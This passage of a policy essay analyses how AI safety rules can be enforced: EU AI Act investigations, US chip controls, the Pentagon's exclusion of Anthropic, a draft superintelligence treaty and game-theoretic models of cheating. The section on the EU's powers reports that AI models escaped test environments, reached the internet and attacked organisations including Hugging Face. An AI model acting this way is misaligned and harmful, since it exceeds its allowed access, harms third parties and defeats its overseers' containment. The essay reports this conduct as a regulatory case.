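A compute threshold is easy for a company to check, but it goes out of date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10^25 operations in 2025 would need about 4 × 10^23 in 2028, well below both thresholds.

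Experts disagree about whether a threshold should rise or fall. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected it to rise so that it would cover only the few largest systems. Scher and colleagues worry about danger from any system above a fixed level of capability, which implies lowering the threshold. The Commission can add smaller models, which partly addresses this danger but makes it harder for a developer to know in advance whether the stricter duties apply.

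### The first test of the EU's powers

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

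KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the European Commission wants to know how many incidents occurred, whether they affected European companies, and how OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their risk assessments since. The Commission had imposed no penalty by early December, so it is too early to judge whether its new powers have made developers more careful.

The companies may have a legal defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that legal experts have therefore questioned whether the Act applies. However, the Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that come from development itself, and Bloomberg's sources thought the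 incidents could count as a failure to do so. If the exemption prevails, a developer could take its greatest risks before release without breaking the rule.

President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The planned investigations seem to be based more on conduct than nationality, since they concern two companies that admitted to similar incidents. But both companies are American, so a fair test would need a European developer whose agents had done the same thing.

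The Commission also has to avoid punishing honesty. Suppose it discovers one in five hidden incidents and fines the companies responsible the full 3 per cent of sales. A company that hid an incident would then expect to lose 0.6 per cent of sales. If the fine for disclosing an incident were higher than that, the company would expect to lose less by hiding it. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents, but this duty deters concealment only if the Commission treats companies that comply much more leniently than those that hide incidents.

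Even the maximum fine may not deter a leading developer. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* puts Anthropic's value at about $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. If a company of that value had yearly sales of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 0.1 per cent of its value. With an even chance of escaping the fine, the company could expect to gain by breaking a rule if this raised its value by more than 0.05 per cent. Losing access to the European market would be a much stronger deterrent, but would also deprive European customers of the model.

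### American controls on chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips. American officials want to limit China's military use of AI, while China's government accuses them of using national security as an excuse to hold the country back. The controls are public and written in general terms, but they depend on where a buyer or user is based, so a Chinese developer that adopted every safety practice in the EU's rules would still be subject to the chip controls.

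The controls therefore give Chinese developers almost no added reason to avoid unsafe conduct, but they may limit those developers' capabilities to some extent. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found some smuggling but considered it relatively small, and that China was years or decades from making equivalent chips without foreign suppliers.

Chinese developers could also rent chips in data centres abroad. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. This forecast does not cover whether Moonshot would test its models more carefully. In the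 race models, a sanction that slows a rival regardless of how it behaves can even encourage unsafe work.

In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's newest models, which made access depend on nationality instead of what a person had done with AI. Critics say the government's review of models before release uses unspecified criteria. If they are right, developers have to guess what would satisfy the reviewers.

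### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon but refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When talks failed in February 2026, the government declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

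The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August the California court set aside the designation made under one statute. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this statute covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and the judge found that it did not cover a supplier enforcing its contract terms in good faith. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about the use of AI.

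In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The statute behind it covers the risk that any person might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks was manipulation. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have good motives but ruled that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The designation lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but does not apply to the whole federal government.

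Under the majority's reading, the penalty depends on conduct, so Anthropic could probably have avoided it by dropping its restrictions. It was harder to predict how the criteria would apply, since two courts disagreed about whether similar statutes covered such restrictions. Anthropic also had little opportunity to respond beforehand. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive the formal determination of 3 March until 19 March.

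Both sides have a reasonable concern about control. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that the California ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Commanders do need to know whether a system will work, but the evidence that Claude would fail was limited. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version after deployment, and that Anthropic had resolved earlier cases of the model refusing tasks. The court that upheld the designation still thought it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

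The Pentagon does not sell AI models, so its penalty against Anthropic was not a sanction on a rival, although Anthropic's competitors may have gained business. The more serious concern for a safety regime is that the penalty discourages developers from limiting dangerous uses of their models. A sanction can deter the wrong conduct even when the difference in consequences between complying and violating is clear.

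The exclusion does not seem to have changed Anthropic's policy. On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the company still refused to allow the uses he wanted, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, but a company worth more than a trillion dollars can absorb that loss. Smaller suppliers might not be able to, so Anthropic's refusal does not show that the sanction failed to deter others.

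Anthropic asked for a rehearing of the case in October, and the government opposed the request in November. Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because the court has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive.

The two judgments also show how far domestic courts can restrain a powerful government. The California judge ruled against the government on a thin record, but the appeals court had earlier refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. The appeals court weighed one company's financial loss against judicial interference with military technology during an active conflict, according to reasoning quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judges may be least willing to restrain a government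 when it claims the stakes are highest.

### A draft treaty led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all cognitive tasks. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Members would have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips in a declared facility open to inspection.

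Under the AI treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would face the same limits as other members, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts five states from its ban on acquiring nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its lead in AI. However, the United States and China would have far more control over enforcement than any other member.

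Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that takes all its active decisions by consensus. A suspicious member could request a challenge inspection, with access to the site required within 24 hours, but the inspection would need the whole council's approval. The United States could therefore veto an inspection of an American site, and China could veto one of a Chinese site. Scher and colleagues model this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no single state can block an inspection under that convention.

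The two leaders, the United States and China, could still monitor each other. Both would receive all the information the treaty's technical body gathers, and both would have inspectors at facilities that conduct monitored training runs. Any such run would need written approval from the American and Chinese inspectors. Other members would have no equivalent power over American or Chinese runs.

If a member tried to build superintelligence anyway, any other member could take what the draft calls protective actions. These range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres, and would normally be used only after sanctions and diplomacy had failed. A member taking such action must publish its purpose and the conditions for ending it, and must stop once the threat has gone. The other members promise not to retaliate.

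On paper, this penalty is based on conduct, and the target has a clear way to end it. In practice, it would bind the United States or China mainly if the other could credibly threaten its data centres. A small country would have the same legal right against both but little ability to use it.

The council would also review whether a protective action was justified. Because the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could strike a competitor's data centre and then block a finding that the attack was improper. The draft forbids using safety as a pretext for wider military aims, but no independent judge would review either country's actions.

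Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent, but those strikes made it much harder for inspectors to establish what Iran was doing. An attack on a secret AI project could similarly destroy computing equipment while leaving everyone less certain about what remained. A nuclear-armed violator might also retaliate, regardless of what it had promised when it signed.

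A state could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still face protective actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could make withdrawal harder by installing switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. Each could then impose a powerful sanction without a military attack. But either could also use the switches against a partner that had complied, which would make false sanctions easier.

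Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign such a treaty. They expect leaders to change their minds if those leaders come to understand the risk, and propose starting with smaller steps such as hotlines and shared information about data centres. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should motivate a halt. Greater concern would make both leaders more willing to comply, but it would not resolve a dispute in which one accused the other of cheating and the accused vetoed the inspection.

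### Chips as a reward for compliance

Belfield's proposal uses access to chips to encourage compliance. An international agency would set safety standards for advanced AI and check whether countries met them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that passed. A country that failed could regain access by complying.

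This would make the current controls on China depend on conduct, and a country would have reason to comply if it valued the chips more than the freedom to ignore the standards. Belfield adds that chips become obsolete within a few years or even months, so countries cannot rely on a stockpile and would keep needing their suppliers' approval.

Belfield acknowledges that countries might see the agreement as unfairly allowing some of them a dangerous capability and denying it to others. Large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent losing access until they had suitable laws. China might also see the agreement as hostile, but Belfield replies that it would at least offer China a way to loosen existing controls. That reply depends on American officials being willing to sell chips to a compliant rival and give up an advantage they now value for reasons other than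 safety.

The agreement could also bind the United States in principle. Many steps in making advanced chips each depend on a single company, and these companies are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A supplier outside the United States could refuse to serve American developers if the US government broke the rules. But these suppliers' governments rely on the United States for trade or protection, so they may be reluctant to enforce the rules against it, which is the second-order enforcement problem again.

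### Whether verification is enough

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. People who favour a race usually assume that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage, and that other states understand this. But a rival that understood this would have a strong reason to attack the project before it finished. A technology able to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would also be extremely dangerous if its developers lost control of it, and if they kept control, it could give them enough power to end democracy at home.

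Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint to a race and races only because it fears the other will. On this view, a treaty with reliable verification would need relatively little punishment, because a state that knew its rival was complying would not want to cheat.

The argument works best against people who already accept both the dangers and the military assumptions. A leader who thinks the risk of losing control is small, or expects to finish before anyone can intervene, may prefer winning to mutual restraint. A leader with that preference will cheat even when certain that the rival is complying. Verification would only show this leader that the rival had fallen behind, so preventing the cheating would also require a penalty.

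Katzke and Futerman also expect verification to be feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would be separate from the wider economy. This is doubtful because companies can use the same data centres to train models and to run them for customers. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could detect large training runs much more easily than dangerous research by an existing model.

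### A test of when cheating pays

Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding a secure processor to each AI chip that could prove how the chip was being used or block prohibited uses. In *Part III* of a series on these flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, they model two powers, each deciding whether to cheat, to assess whether an agreement based on such chips would last. They give a formula for when states prefer restraint.

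If both comply, each gets a payoff of 1. If one cheats, the other eventually finds out and they race. Winning the race safely is worth W, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If the race ends in catastrophe with probability d, and the power that cheats first has a probability q of winning otherwise, its expected payoff is

W × (1 − d) × q

Both sides comply as long as the expected value of cheating, as a multiple of the value of the existing balance, is less than 1. Aarne and Petrie suggest that victory is worth at most 1.5 times the existing balance and that the risk of catastrophe is at least 10 per cent. If q is the cheat's chance of winning, the condition at those limits is 1.5 × 0.9 × q < 1, so cheating is worthwhile only if q exceeds about 74 per cent.

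The table shows how the limit on q changes with the other two values. "Any" means that complying is better even if the cheat is certain to win every race that does not end in catastrophe.

| Risk of catastrophe | Victory worth 1.2 | Victory worth 1.5 | Victory worth 2 | Victory worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88% | 70% | 53% | 35% |
| 10% | 93% | 74% | 56% | 37% |
| 20% | Any | 83% | 63% | 42% |
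| 40% | Any | Any | 83% | 56% |

The main result is correct, but Aarne and Petrie misstate a related condition. They write that complying is best, whatever the cheat's chance of winning (q), if the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1/W, where W is the value of victory. Setting q to 1 in their formula gives 1 − 1/W. When W is 1.5, the risk therefore has to exceed 33 per cent, not 67. When W is 3, it has to exceed 67 per cent, not 33, so under their version an agreement would wrongly count as completely safe at a risk of 40 per cent. The two versions agree only when W is 2.

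Whether a power would cheat depends heavily on how much it values victory. Aarne and Petrie note that this value would be between 2 and 10 if states valued territory and resources in proportion to their size. At a value of 2 and a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, a power would cheat if it thought its chance of winning was above 56 per cent, so a modest head start might be enough to make it cheat. Their figure of 1.5 is a judgement about how much leaders want dominance, unsupported by any measurement.

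Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe also makes the agreement look more stable. If losing the race were worth 0.3, the limit in their main case would fall from 74 to about 68 per cent. Overconfidence is another problem. Both powers may believe that cheating first would give them a 75 per cent chance of winning, and then both would cheat, even though they cannot both have that chance.

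Better inspections shorten the time a cheat can work in secret, which keeps its chance of winning closer to 50 per cent. But if AI speeds up AI research, each undetected week would give the cheat a larger lead, so inspectors would have to find violations sooner to provide the same protection.

### What it would take for a leader to join

A leader may already have a large advantage before signing. Aarne and Petrie say that even a power with an 80 per cent chance of winning might join, given plausible values. It would not join in their main example, where victory is worth 1.5, an equal agreement is worth 1 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, because it would expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing. With the other values unchanged, it would join only if the risk of catastrophe were above about 17 per cent or it valued victory at less than about 1.39.

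The shortfall is small enough that the weaker power could offer concessions, as Aarne and Petrie suggest. It expects only 0.27 from a race, so it should accept a treaty that gave it much less than an equal share. If the leader's payoff rose from 1 to 1.10 and the weaker power's fell to 0.90, both would prefer the treaty. The concession might be a larger share of permitted computing or of the profits from AI. Lighter inspections would be dangerous, because they would raise the leader's chance of winning if it cheated and could cancel the benefit of the larger payoff.

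Other countries could instead penalise the leader for racing. In this example, any penalty worth more than 0.08 to the leader would make it prefer the treaty. In Aarne and Petrie's formula, the only consequence of cheating is the race itself, so the formula does not show who would be willing to impose a penalty.

Chips that automatically block prohibited work could reduce the need for penalties. But if one power found a way around the restrictions, its rival's chips would still be restricted, and the first power could gain a larger lead than under an agreement that relied on inspections alone. Aarne and Petrie think this might make states less willing to sign.

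Somebody would also have to approve changes to the chips' rules. If three powers decided by majority vote, two could combine to make demands on the third. If they had to agree unanimously, one power could threaten to let the existing rules expire and stop everyone's work unless it got its way. Aarne and Petrie consider building limits on future rules into the chips, so that no later update could favour or harm a particular state. They conclude that this would be hard, because engineers would have to express a general idea of fairness as precise technical instructions.
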